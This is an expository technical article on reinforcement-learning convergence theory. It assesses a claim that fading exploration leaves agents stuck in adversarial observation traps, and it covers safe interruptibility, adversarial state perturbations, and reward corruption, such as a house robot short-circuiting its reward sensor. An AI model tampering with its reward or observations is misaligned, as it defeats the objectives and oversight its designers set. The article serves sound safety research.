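# The trade-off between optimality in the limit and escape from adversarial traps in reinforcement learning

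## Background: how a learner is proved to become optimal

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward over time. The agent does not know its surroundings in advance, so it must sometimes explore, which means taking an action that looks inferior to find out whether it is. From the 1990s on, theorists proved that several simple learning rules converge on the best possible behaviour, provided that the agent never stops exploring but does so less and less often. In *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018) argued that this decline in exploration is dangerous. If an adversary falsifies what the agent perceives and so leads it into a bad state, a random action may be the only way out, and an agent that almost never acts at random stays there.

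Whether they are right depends on what exactly the older proofs establish, and on which of their conditions require exploration to fade.

### Decision processes and optimal policies

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, an expected reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value from a state s is the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … of the discounted rewards the agent collects by following it from s. An optimal policy has the highest value from every state, and every finite MDP has one.

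Learning theory mostly works with Q-values. The Q-value of action a in state s is the expected discounted reward from taking a once and following the policy afterwards. For an optimal policy the Q-values, written Q⋆, satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q⋆(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max_b Q⋆(s′, b), summed over all next states s′.

In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The equation has exactly one solution, Q⋆. An agent that knows Q⋆ can act optimally by choosing the action with the highest Q⋆ in each state.

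Here is a process with two states, adapted from an example by Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, with γ = 0.5:

| State | Action | Reward | Next state | Q⋆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | a | 1 | s₂ | 2 |
| s₁ | b | 0.9 | s₁ | 1.9 |
| s₂ | a | 1 | s₁ | 2 |
| s₂ | b | 0 | s₁ | 1 |

Always taking action a earns 1 per step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. Staying in s₁ by always taking b earns 0.9 per step, for a total of 1.8. The table lists 1.9 for b in s₁ because Q⋆ assumes a single b followed by optimal behaviour.

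The classical theorems assume that the agent always knows which state it is in, as it does in an MDP. A partially observable process drops that assumption. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, applied techniques from operations research to such problems. The model adds a set of observations and an observation function O(o | a, s′), the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′. An ordinary MDP is the special case in which every state produces its own observation with certainty. If a faulty sensor reported s₁ in both states of the example, the agent would have one row of estimates for both. Action b would sometimes earn 0.9 and sometimes nothing, and the agent could not tell from the current observation which to expect.

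### Learning from experience

A learner knows neither the transition probabilities nor the rewards, so it cannot simply solve the Bellman equation. It keeps a table of estimates and corrects one entry after each step. Suppose that in state s it takes action a, receives reward r and lands in s′. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, makes the correction

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) ],

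where the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the new evidence. Sarsa (state, action, reward, state, action) waits until the agent has picked its next action a′ and then makes the correction

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) ].

Suppose α = 0.5 and every Q-value is 0 except Q(s₁, a), which is 1. The agent takes a in s₂, earns 1, and then explores with b in s₁. Q-learning updates Q(s₂, a) using the value of the best action in s₁, which is a, and raises it to 0.75. Sarsa uses the value of b, the action the agent took, and raises Q(s₂, a) only to 0.5. Q-learning is off-policy because it estimates the value of optimal behaviour, regardless of how the agent acts. Sarsa is on-policy because it estimates the value of the agent's own behaviour, including exploration.

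Neither rule specifies which action to take. Under ε-greedy exploration, the agent draws an action uniformly at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the greedy action, the one with the highest current estimate. The random draw can also pick the greedy action, so the probability of a non-greedy action is less than ε. Åslund and colleagues call this probability ψ. For ε-greedy exploration, ψ = ε − ε/|A|, where |A| is the number of actions, so ψ is ε/2 with two actions and 0.9ε with ten.

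With heavy exploration, the two methods can rank different actions as best. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) gives a three-state process in which one action has a value of 75.8 and another 74.9 for an agent that never explores, but 58.6 and 58.8 for an agent that explores half the time. In the two-state process, Q-learning ranks a above b in s₁ under any amount of exploration, but Sarsa ranks b above a once ψ exceeds 0.3, because a leads to s₂, where a wrong action taken while exploring loses the most reward.

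### The convergence theorem and its conditions

In *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993) treated Q-learning as stochastic approximation, the mathematics of solving an equation from noisy samples, to prove that it converges. Singh and colleagues then extended the argument to Sarsa and to the policy that the agent follows while learning. Under the conditions below, the estimates converge to Q⋆ and this policy converges to an optimal one, both with probability one.

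The process has to be finite, so that a table can hold all the estimates, and communicating, which means that the agent can get from every state to every other. The second requirement matters because a learner corrects an entry only when it visits it. Nanda and Chen (2025), in *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies*, show what goes wrong otherwise with an almost trivial process. Each state has one action, every reward is 1 and γ is 0, so every true value is 1. If the process contains a state to which the agent cannot return, then for some initial table the error never falls below a fixed amount, whatever the learning rates. (For environments with irreversible mistakes theorists use a weaker standard, asymptotic optimality, which compares the agent with the best it could still do from where it now stands.)

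Convergence proofs usually assume that rewards stay within fixed bounds. With γ below 1, this keeps every Q-value finite and ensures that the noise in a single sample has finite variance. Singh and colleagues require only finite variance in their theorem. Manenti and Iannelli (2026), in *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, still list finite sets and bounded rewards as standard assumptions of the field.

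The learning rates for each state and action must have an infinite sum, but the sum of their squares must be finite. The infinite sum lets the estimate reach its target from any starting point. Suppose the target never changes, so that each correction with learning rate α multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α. If α = 1/(n + 1) at the nth correction, the factors are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and their product shrinks to zero. If α = 1/(n + 1)², the factors are 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, their product tends to 1/2, and half the initial error never disappears. The finite sum of squares makes the noise die out. A constant α violates this second condition, and Nanda and Chen's bound on the mean squared error then falls quickly at first but levels off at a value that depends on α.

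The last two conditions concern exploration. Singh and colleagues together call them GLIE, "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration". The agent must take each action infinitely often in every state it visits infinitely often, and in the limit it must take the greedy action with probability one.

Infinite exploration and greediness in the limit play different roles in the proof. If two tables are put into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, the largest gap between the results is at most γ times the largest gap between the tables. Each correction in Q-learning therefore moves the table towards Q⋆ on average, and infinite exploration is enough for every entry to converge. Sarsa's correction differs from Q-learning's by the term γ[Q(s′, a′) − max_b Q(s′, b)], which is zero whenever a′ is greedy. As non-greedy actions become rare, the average of this term goes to zero, and Sarsa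 also converges to Q⋆. Sarsa therefore needs greediness in the limit to learn Q⋆, while Q-learning converges to Q⋆ even if it never stops exploring and needs greediness only for its behaviour to become optimal.

### Why exploration must last, and why it must fade

The limit on how quickly ε may fall comes from the Borel–Cantelli lemma. If the probabilities of a sequence of events have a finite sum, then with probability one only finitely many of the events happen. If the sum is infinite and the events are independent, then with probability one infinitely many happen. An agent's choices are not independent, because each one changes the estimates that later choices depend on, so Singh and colleagues use an extended version of the lemma with probabilities conditional on the past.

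If an agent sets ε = 1/n at its nth visit to a state with two actions, it tries both actions infinitely often, because the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. But it explores slowly, with an expected total of about seven non-greedy actions over the first million visits. With ε = 1/n², the series adds up to only 1.64, so the expected number of non-greedy actions over all time is 0.82. With probability 0.36, the agent never takes one. In that case, if its initial table put a far below b in s₁, it would stay with b and earn 0.9 per step forever.

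In the 1/n schedule, n is the number of visits to the particular state. If ε depends instead on the total number of steps t, ε = 1/t can fall too fast. Reaching some state may take two exploratory steps in a row, which happens with a probability of order 1/t², and those probabilities have a finite sum. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let ε fall like 1/log t when it depends on t, since the sum of any fixed power of 1/log t is still infinite.

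Exploration must also fade if the agent is to become optimal, because exploring loses reward even when the agent knows Q⋆ perfectly. In the two-state process, an agent that knows Q⋆ but keeps ε at 0.1, so that ψ is 0.05, earns 0.973 per step on average instead of 1, and no further learning recovers the difference. Singh and colleagues, who were not considering an adversary, wrote that an agent whose exploration decays may come to act optimally but becomes slower to adapt, whereas one that explores persistently stays adaptive but never becomes optimal in the standard sense.

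### Regret, and three claims that are easy to confuse

Regret measures what learning costs along the way. For tasks that come in separate episodes, Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, define it as the optimal expected return minus the expected return of the policy in use, added up over all episodes so far. For a single endless run with discounting, Singh, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation*, use

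R(N) = (1 − γ) Σ [ V⋆(sₙ) − Vₙ ], summed over steps n = 1 to N,

where V⋆(sₙ) is the optimal value of the state at step n and Vₙ is the discounted reward that the agent can in fact expect from there on. The factor 1 − γ converts the loss to the scale of a single step. Linear regret means that the average loss per step never disappears. The agent with ε fixed at 0.1 has linear regret, about 27,000 after a million steps.

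"The algorithm converges" can mean that the estimates approach Q⋆ or that the agent's behaviour approaches an optimal policy. A regret bound is a different claim, that the total loss grows slowly.

A learner's estimates can converge to the optimal values without its behaviour becoming optimal. In the two-state process, a Q-learner that always acts uniformly at random learns Q⋆ but keeps earning 0.8 per step. An agent can also behave optimally with wrong estimates. If it happens to choose a in both states and never tries b, it behaves optimally even though its estimate of b's value may be arbitrarily wrong.

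If the agent's behaviour converges, its average loss per step goes to zero, but this can happen slowly. If the agent that knows Q⋆ uses ε = 1/log t, its behaviour converges, but its regret after a million steps is still around 21,000, not much better than with ε fixed at 0.1. Singh, Chandak and colleagues proved the first regret bounds for plain Q-learning in the discounted setting, and these too can be weak even when the estimates converge. Under Boltzmann exploration, in which the agent increasingly favours actions with higher estimates, the estimates converge with probability one, but the regret bound depends on the smallest difference in value between a best and an inferior action. In the two-state process that difference is 0.1, and the best bound their theorem gives grows roughly like N^0.997, which is almost linear. For a smoothed form of ε-greedy exploration, they get a bound close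 to N^0.9 whatever the difference. These are upper limits, so the true regret may be smaller. Other designs have much better guarantees. *Provably Efficient and Agile Randomized Q-Learning* (2025) presents a variant for episodic tasks whose regret grows like the square root of the number of steps, and only logarithmically when the best action is always better by a fixed margin.

Low regret does not imply that an agent's behaviour converges. An agent that acts as badly as possible in episodes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and perfectly in all the others, makes 20 errors in its first million episodes. Its regret grows only logarithmically, even though it never stops making errors. Dann and colleagues prove that regret guarantees have this weakness in general, and they point out that in medicine an algorithm with an optimal regret bound could still give infinitely many patients the worst possible treatment.

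Even convergence of behaviour is a statement about probabilities. A GLIE agent takes non-greedy actions infinitely often, as the Borel–Cantelli argument requires, but late in learning it is very unlikely to take one at any given step. For a Q-learner, only the claims about behaviour and regret constrain ψ. Optimal behaviour in the limit requires the probability of every inferior action to go to zero. Sublinear regret requires nearly as much, since the share of steps spent on actions that lose reward must vanish on average.

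## What an adversarial trap is

Until 2018, research on interrupting learning agents dealt with two parties, an agent and an operator who can override it. Orseau and Armstrong asked how to keep an agent from learning to avoid or seek these overrides. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended the question to several agents that learn side by side. They assumed that every agent knows the state with certainty, but they allowed for malicious operators. In one example, two self-driving cars share a narrow road, and the driver of the front car sometimes takes over and brakes. A malicious driver could time the braking so that the car behind learns to drive dangerously. They called such an operator "Byzantine", a term from distributed computing for a participant that may behave arbitrarily badly.

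In May 2018, Åslund and colleagues added a third party, the adversary, who corrupts what the agent perceives. *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning (Master Thesis version)* (Åslund, 2018), a thesis at EPFL, presented the same model a month later. In both, "adversary" covers errors in the agent's perception, disturbances in the environment and software bugs as well as deliberate attackers. An attacker may also target the operator, for instance by slipping faster music into a car's playlist so that the person inside feels less inclined to intervene.

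### The car and the ambush

Åslund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical self-driving car that receives traffic reports by radio. An attacker broadcasts false reports of jams on the main roads, so a car that always takes the route it believes is fastest turns onto a small forest road, where the attacker is waiting. A car that sometimes picks a different route is harder to ambush, but some of its journeys are slower. Researchers now study similar attacks. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), for example, describes an adversary that learns to alter a driving agent's observations over several steps until the agent does something unsafe.

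Randomness protects the car in the story by making it unpredictable, but does little for a car that is already on the forest road. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments that Åslund and colleagues cite in support of random exploration, includes a case where unpredictability also helps. An agent chooses between two boxes, and an opponent who has watched its past choices puts the reward in the box the agent is less likely to open. An agent with a fixed habit keeps finding its box empty, so it has to randomise.

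The formal example in the preprint does not involve unpredictability, only whether an agent already in the bad state will ever take the action that lets it escape.

### Susceptible and infected processes

The definition uses the observation function O(o | a, s′) of a partially observable process. Each state sᵢ has its own proper observation oᵢ. At some moment t₀ the link between them breaks:

- when t < t₀, O(oᵢ | a, sᵢ) = 1 for every state sᵢ;
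- when t ≥ t₀, O(oᵢ | a, sᵢ) < 1 for at least one state sᵢ.

Åslund and colleagues call the process a susceptible MDP before t₀ and an infected MDP from t₀ on. A susceptible MDP is an ordinary MDP, and the classical convergence theorems apply. After infection, at least one state sometimes or always looks like something else to the agent, but the transitions and rewards stay the same. The convergence theorem that Åslund and colleagues prove for their own learners assumes, among other things, that the MDP stays susceptible, so it gives no guarantee about learning after t₀.

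*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines a closely related model that is now better known, the state-adversarial MDP, in which an adversary shows the agent a state ν(s) in place of the true state s. The adversary must pick ν(s) from a set B(s) of permitted substitutes, such as the positions within a satellite navigation system's margin of error. An infected MDP has no such limit, so any state may be shown in place of any other. The adversary in a state-adversarial MDP is stronger in another way, because it picks the substitution that most harms the agent's particular policy, while the observation function in an infected MDP changes without regard to the policy. Zhang and colleagues argue that the observation probabilities of a partially observable process cannot express a worst-case adversary.

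Both models assume the substitution of one state for another. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) demonstrates one way to cause it in agents that plan with a learned model of their surroundings. In its "state hallucination attack", small changes to the observation push the model's internal encoding towards that of a different state, so the planner works from the wrong state.

### The three-state example

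Åslund and colleagues argue from a process with three states, x, y and z, and two ordinary actions:

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | a | +15 | y |
| x | b | −1 | x |
| y | a | +0.1 | z |
| y | b | +0.1 | x |
| z | a | −30 | z |
| z | b | +16 | y |

The operator can interrupt the agent only in y.

From state y, the agent can go to x or z and then return. A round trip through z takes two steps and earns a reward of 0.1 + 16, or 8.05 per step. A round trip through x earns 0.1 + 15, or 7.55 per step. The optimal policy therefore takes action a in y and b in z, and the agent alternates between these two states. With γ = 0.9, the values under this policy are 84.7 for z, 83.7 for x and 76.3 for y, so z is the best state to be in before infection.

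Suppose that from t₀ on, z always produces the observation of y. The next time the agent enters z, it observes y and takes a, as it would in y. It earns −30, stays in z and repeats this at every step, for a discounted total of −300. The operator cannot help, because interruption works only in y. Taking b once would return the agent to y and earn 16, but a greedy agent never takes b when it observes y, and an agent whose exploration fades does so less and less often.

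An optimal agent in this example visits z on every second step, so the adversary does not have to lure it there. The false observation alone turns the visit into a trap.

Whether z is a trap also depends on the policy. An agent that took b whenever it saw y would alternate between y and x and earn 7.55 per step, only 0.5 less than the optimum. If the infection caught it in z, it would leave with its first action. But if x were disguised as y instead, this agent would take b in x, stay there and lose 1 per step, while an agent that takes a in y would leave immediately. An adversary who knows the policy and can choose the disguise can therefore trap any agent that always responds to y in the same way, but cannot permanently hold one that takes each action with some fixed positive probability. This is a stronger argument for randomness than the original one, in which the disguise is fixed and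 a cautious deterministic policy does well. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point with a three-state process, where the adversary reduces the optimal policy's reward to zero but cannot affect a policy that acts at random in every state.

### Four things called traps

After infection, state z is an escapable trap because some action leaves it, but the agent's greedy policy does not take that action. The nearest match outside this literature comes from robotics and has no attacker. *TAMPC* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies robots that push an object or insert a peg into a hole and run into walls that were absent from their training data. It treats a fixed controller and its environment as a dynamical system. A trap is an attractor of that system that contains no goal state, where an attractor is a smallest set of states that the system never leaves once inside. To escape, the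 robot has to change its controller, the controller's model of the world or the cost function that the controller minimises. The infected z fits this definition when the greedy policy is frozen, but it is unusually shallow because one correct action is enough to leave it. Some of the robots' traps take many suitable actions to leave, and in some tasks random actions were not enough to escape.

Much of learning theory uses the word "trap" only for something worse, which the agent cannot escape. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines a trap as a state that forces regret to grow linearly once the agent has reached it. In Kosoy's example, action a in the first state earns 1 each time, while action b leads to a second state where every action earns 0 forever. If the roles of a and b might be swapped, the agent cannot find out without risking a reward of 0 forever. *TW-CRL*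 (2025), a paper on learning rewards from demonstrations, defines a trap by transitions alone, as a non-goal state where every action leads to another trap state. The false observation in z does not create an inescapable trap, because b still works. Åslund and colleagues exclude inescapable traps by assuming that the susceptible MDP is communicating. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, make the same assumption and say it means that the agent can never get stuck in a trap. The two papers are consistent only because they use "stuck" differently. The distinction matters in practice because the random actions that free an agent from an escapable trap can take it into an inescapable one.

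An agent's own learning process can also trap it, even when nothing is wrong with the environment or the observations. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Han et al., 2026) constructs a task in which the agent chooses between two branches, S and E, and then has to reproduce the values of two of three features. Its internal representation has only two dimensions, so the three features have to share them. Branch S never requires features 1 and 2 together, so an agent that always chooses S does best when those two share a dimension. Branch E requires them together half the time, and the sharing causes errors. In one version of the task, an agent with this representation gets −0.5 from E and 0 from S, so it keeps choosing S. It would earn 0.5 if it switched to E and refitted its representation.

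The agent in this task is stuck at a policy, even though it could choose E at any step. Occasionally choosing E at random does not help much. In the same version of the task, an agent that starts out choosing E less than about 38% of the time drifts back to S, and Shi and colleagues prove that the trap remains even if the agent must keep choosing each branch with some small probability. In z, by contrast, any fixed positive probability of choosing b eventually gets the agent out.

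Corrupted rewards keep an agent in a bad state by making that state look good. Everitt and colleagues describe a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading. They model this with a true reward function, an observed one, and a corruption function that turns the true reward into the observed reward in each state. The robot knows it is in the shower, and if a random action took it out, it would go back. The agent in z, by contrast, is mistaken about where it is but receives its true reward of −30 at every step. Taking a in the real y has always earned 0.1, so an agent that compared its recent rewards with its expectations could notice the mistake. Åslund and colleagues deliberately leave out beliefs, the estimates of the hidden state that agents in partially observable processes usually maintain, because in the worst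 case the agent could not trust them.

False observations and false rewards can also occur together. In one *AI Safety Gridworlds* environment, the agent has to water tomatoes and can put a bucket on its head, which makes every tomato look watered. Its reward depends on how many tomatoes look watered, so the bucket corrupts both its observations and its reward. An infected MDP does not cover this case, because its rewards do not depend on what the agent observes.

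### Faults, short attacks and early attacks

An MDP can be infected without an attacker. A faulty sensor that makes z look like y has the same effect as a person who does so on purpose, and Zhang and colleagues likewise use their adversary to represent the worst case of ordinary measurement error. A fault differs from an attack in that it does not adapt to the agent's policy.

However, the definition is so broad that many infected processes contain no trap. Suppose the sensor shows y instead of z on a random 1% of the steps the agent spends in z. The process is infected, but an agent that takes action a by mistake will almost certainly see z correctly at the next step and leave. Its average reward falls from 8.05 to 7.86 per step. If the sensor fails on more than about 2.6% of these steps, the agent would do better to go through x. A greedy agent stays in z forever only if the sensor fails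 every time.

The definition requires some observation to remain unreliable at every moment from t₀ on, so it excludes attacks that end. Real attacks can be intermittent. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows the agent to receive the true state at some steps and a false one at others. In the three-state example, the trap lasts exactly as long as the attack. Once the agent observes z correctly again, it takes b and escapes, having lost about 38 per step compared with the optimum. The damage outlasts a short attack when the state itself is bad. For the car on the forest road, accurate traffic reports will not remove the ambush. An adversary can exploit this. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attacker alters only some of an agent's observations to lure it to a chosen state.

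The timing of the attack relative to learning matters most. Much of the literature considers attacks on a finished policy, and *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* defines state perturbation attacks this way. Åslund and colleagues' definition allows the agent to keep learning, but their claim that it gets stuck holds only if learning is over. With γ = 0.9, the agent's estimates for a and b in y are 76.3 and 75.4. If it is still learning with a learning rate of 0.1, a single step with a reward of −30 lowers the estimate for a by about 3.8. The agent then prefers b, and its next action takes it out of z without any exploration. The escape is slow only if the learning rate has become very small, as the convergence theorems require in the long run. The trap therefore depends on a decline in both exploration and the learning rate, but the preprint discusses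 only exploration.

An infection that is present from the start does even less harm here. The agent never sees z as a separate state, but while exploring, it finds that when it sees y, it sometimes loses 30 by taking action a and never does by taking action b. It learns to take b and earns 7.55 per step, while an agent with a finished policy would earn −30.

Early attacks can be harmful because an attacker can choose the false information that the agent learns from. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) analyses attackers who alter the perceived states during training, so that the agent learns the best policy for a fake environment. Suppose that an attacker swaps the observations of y and z in the three-state process throughout training, so that the agent learns to take a when it sees z and b when it sees y. Once the attack stops, the agent observes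 every state correctly and alternates between y and x, earning 7.55 per step. But if anything moves it into z, it will take a, lose 30 and stay there for as long as its policy remains fixed. The process is no longer infected under the definition, but z is still an escapable trap.

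## Why fading exploration blocks escape

In the three-state example, a greedy agent never leaves z once z looks like y. From this, Åslund and colleagues conclude in a single paragraph that an agent should never become completely greedy if there are states in which the operator cannot interrupt it. But the decline in exploration is only one of the things the paragraph relies on. Fading exploration is what traps the agent only if all of the following are true:

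- An exit exists, meaning that some action leads out of the bad state.
- The exit is not the greedy action for the observation that the agent receives.
- The agent chooses its action from its current observation alone.
- The attack comes late, when the agent has almost stopped exploring.
- The agent's estimates change slowly, so its losses do not soon alter its preferences.

Exploration can free the agent from z only because b leads out. Each of the three states can be disguised as either of the other two, giving six possible disguises. The greedy action is a in x and y, and b in z. If x looks like y, or y like x, the agent still takes a and nothing changes. If y looks like z, the agent takes b there and alternates between y and x, earning 7.55 per step instead of 8.05. If x looks like z, the agent stays in x and loses 1 per step, but an agent that follows the optimal policy reaches x only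 by exploring. The disaster happens when z looks like x or y, because the greedy action is then a, which keeps the agent in z. An attacker would choose one of these two disguises, whereas a fault that produced one of the six at random would cause the disaster one time in three.

The restriction to the current observation matters because an agent needs only one step of memory to detect the trap. Before the infection, taking a in y always led to z. If the agent sees y, takes a and sees y again, it has evidence that something is wrong and could respond by taking b. The classical theorems do not cover an agent with this memory. Singh and colleagues let the choice of action depend on the current state, the current estimates, the time and the number of visits to the state, but not on the previous observation.

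An agent that satisfies the assumptions of the convergence theorem will eventually meet the last two conditions. GLIE makes its exploration fade, and the finite sum of squared learning rates makes its estimates slow to change.

### Evidence from trained agents

The preprint's empirical support is an observation from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, in the room where an opponent hides the reward in the box that the agent is less likely to open. One agent tested there, a neural-network version of Q-learning called Rainbow, learned to walk up into a wall and keep pushing until an exploratory move sent it left or right. This strategy made its choice of box random, as the task requires, and worked reasonably well at first. But the experimenters lowered ε from 1 to 0.01 over 900,000 steps, and by the end the strategy worked poorly. With four possible moves and ε = 0.01, the agent moves left or right with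 probability 0.005 on each step, so it has only a 39% chance of doing so within 100 steps.

Rainbow was pushing against a real wall and received no false observations, so the result supports the narrower point that an agent that relies on exploratory moves to get unstuck gets worse at it as ε falls. A second agent, A2C, which learns its action probabilities directly, settled on a randomised policy and solved the room almost optimally. In this room, fading exploration harms only an agent that has no other source of randomness.

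Another environment in the same suite is closer to a late infection. The agent learns to cross a bridge over lava, and after training the designers move the bridge by one cell. Rainbow and A2C then scored an average of −72.5 and −78.5 per episode. Some agents ran straight into the lava, and some pushed against the same wall for the whole episode. The agents at the wall were in an escapable trap, which arose without an attacker because the environment no longer matched what they had learned.

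### Escape at a fixed rate of exploration

Suppose first that the agent's estimates no longer change and that it takes the non-greedy action with a constant probability ψ. Each step in z is then an independent draw. The agent stays for H steps with probability (1 − ψ)^H, so the probability that it leaves within H steps is

1 − (1 − ψ)^H.

For H = 100, this is 63% if ψ is 0.01, 9.5% if ψ is 0.001, and 0 if ψ is 0. 

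The abstract of the preprint describes a trade-off between the probability of following the optimal policy in the limit and the probability of escape. If the agent takes its greedy action with probability p = 1 − ψ at each step, it leaves the trap within H steps with probability 1 − p^H. Raising p always lowers the chance of escape, and at p = 1 the chance is zero for every H. A 95% chance of leaving within 100 steps requires a ψ of about 0.03, while the same chance within ten steps requires about 0.26, a rate of exploration few designers would accept in normal operation.

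The agent takes 1/ψ steps on average to leave, and it loses 30 on each step except the last. With ψ = 0.01, it loses 2,970 on average, and with ψ = 0.001, it loses almost 30,000.

With more than two actions, escape depends on the probability of the particular action that leads out. Under ε-greedy exploration, this probability is ε/|A|. The learners that Nanda and Chen analyse mix a uniform policy with one that favours higher estimates, so every action always has at least this probability. Such a learner therefore leaves within H steps with probability at least 1 − (1 − ε/|A|)^H, whichever action is the exit. With ten actions and ε = 0.1, this lower bound is again 63% for 100 steps.

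However, an agent that leaves z soon returns. Action b takes it to the real y, where its greedy action a takes it straight back. If ψ is 0.01, the agent returns to z on the next step 99% of the time. Over the long run it spends 99% of its steps in z and earns −29.2 per step, barely better than the −30 of an agent that never explores. Random escape is valuable in this example because y is the one state where the operator can interrupt. Åslund and colleagues worry about greediness because, they say, it keeps the agent from reaching a situation where the operator can undo the harm. Unless the operator interrupts in y or the agent learns from being there, permanent exploration would reduce reward before the attack and barely increase it afterwards.

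### Waiting times when exploration fades

If exploration fades as ε = 1/t and there are two actions, then ψ = 1/(2t). An agent that enters the trap at time t′ is still there at time t with probability equal to the product of the factors 1 − 1/(2s) for s from t′ + 1 to t. This product is close to √(t′/t).

The probability that the agent is still trapped at step t, √(t′/t), tends to zero as t grows, so the agent eventually escapes with probability one, but the wait may be very long. The probability falls to one half at t = 4t′, so the median wait is 3t′ steps, three times as long as the agent had run before the attack. For a 90% chance of escape, the agent has to wait 99t′ steps. The mean wait is infinite, because it equals the sum of the probabilities of still being trapped at each later step, and that sum grows without bound.

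These numbers are sensitive to details that don't affect the convergence theorem. Singh and colleagues show that ε = c/n is GLIE for any c between 0 and 1, where n is the number of visits to the current state. If n′ is the value of n at the attack, the median wait rises from 3n′ to 15n′ when c = 0.5. It rises to 1,023n′ when c is close to 1 but there are ten actions and only one leads out.

When ε depends on n, the agent's exploration rate in the trap depends on how many times it has observed y. An agent that alternates between y and z before the attack sees y on every other step, so n′ is about half of t′. In the trap, it sees y on every step, so its exploration fades twice as fast as before.

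Slower schedules shorten the wait considerably. Orseau and Armstrong use ε = c/√n or ε = c/log t. With c = 1, the mean wait is about 2√n′ steps for the first and 2 log t′ for the second. Singh and colleagues also give a GLIE schedule for Boltzmann exploration. With two actions, it sets the probability of the inferior one to exactly 1/(n + 1), whatever the estimates are, so the chance of still being in the trap is about n′/n and the median wait is n′.

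The table compares these rules under an attack that starts when t or n, whichever the rule uses, reaches a thousand or a million. The logarithm is natural and c is 1.

| Exploration | Leaves within 100 steps, attack at 1,000 | Leaves within 100 steps, attack at 1,000,000 | Median wait, attack at 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ψ = 0.01, constant | 63% | 63% | 69 |
| ε = 1/log t | 99.9% | 97% | 19 |
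| ε = 1/√n | 79% | 4.9% | about 1,400 |
| Boltzmann, GLIE schedule | 9.1% | 0.01% | 1,000,000 |
| ε = 1/n | 4.7% | 0.005% | 3,000,000 |

In every row but the first, the agent's behaviour becomes optimal in the limit. A designer who wants that property can still choose between a median wait of 19 steps and one of three million. With the slow schedule, ε = 1/log t, the agent loses reward along the way because it still acts randomly on 7% of steps after a million steps.

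### Did earlier work set the chance of escape to zero?

According to the preprint's abstract, earlier work on interruptible agents aimed for them to follow the optimal policy with probability one in the limit, which implicitly set their probability of escape to zero. Whether that probability is actually zero depends on how long the agent has to escape.

The abstract is right in the limit about escape within a fixed number of steps H. The probability of leaving within H steps is at most the sum of the values of ψ during those steps, and if ψ fades to zero, this sum approaches zero as the attack comes later. However, the abstract is wrong about whether the agent in the three-state example ever escapes. Infinite exploration requires the probabilities of b to have an infinite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli argument the agent eventually takes b with probability one, however late the attack. Both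 results hold for every GLIE schedule. A schedule such as ε = 1/n² would make permanent capture likely, since an agent attacked after a thousand observations of y would have only about one chance in 2,000 of ever leaving, but this schedule explores too little to satisfy the convergence theorem.

The abstract's criticism is aimed mainly at Orseau and Armstrong, whose schedules are among the safer ones, though they chose them for a different reason. In their model, the probability that an interruption takes effect rises towards one, which leaves the agent fewer chances to explore in the states where the operator can interrupt it. To keep exploration infinite there, they make ε fall like 1/√n. The probability that no interruption takes effect also falls like 1/√n, so the product falls like 1/n. In z the operator cannot interrupt, so the agent explores at the full rate ε, which falls more slowly.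 With ε = 1/log t, the chance of leaving z within 100 steps stays above one half unless the attack comes later than about step 10³¹, which is longer than any real agent will run.

The criticism applies even less to the other main work in this line. El Mhamdi and colleagues replaced asymptotic optimality with a weaker requirement, which Åslund and colleagues restate in their appendix. Under this requirement, the agent must keep trying every action in every state, and interruptions must not affect how it updates its estimates. Neither condition requires the agent to become greedy, so an agent with ψ fixed at 0.01 can satisfy both.

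For one kind of trap, the abstract is nearly right even about escape at any time. Suppose the bad region consisted of two states that both look like y, and the agent had to take b twice in a row to get out. Under ε = 1/n, the probability of doing so starting at the nth observation of y is about 1/(4n²). These probabilities have a finite sum. If the attack comes after a thousand observations, the agent has about a 0.025% chance of ever escaping.

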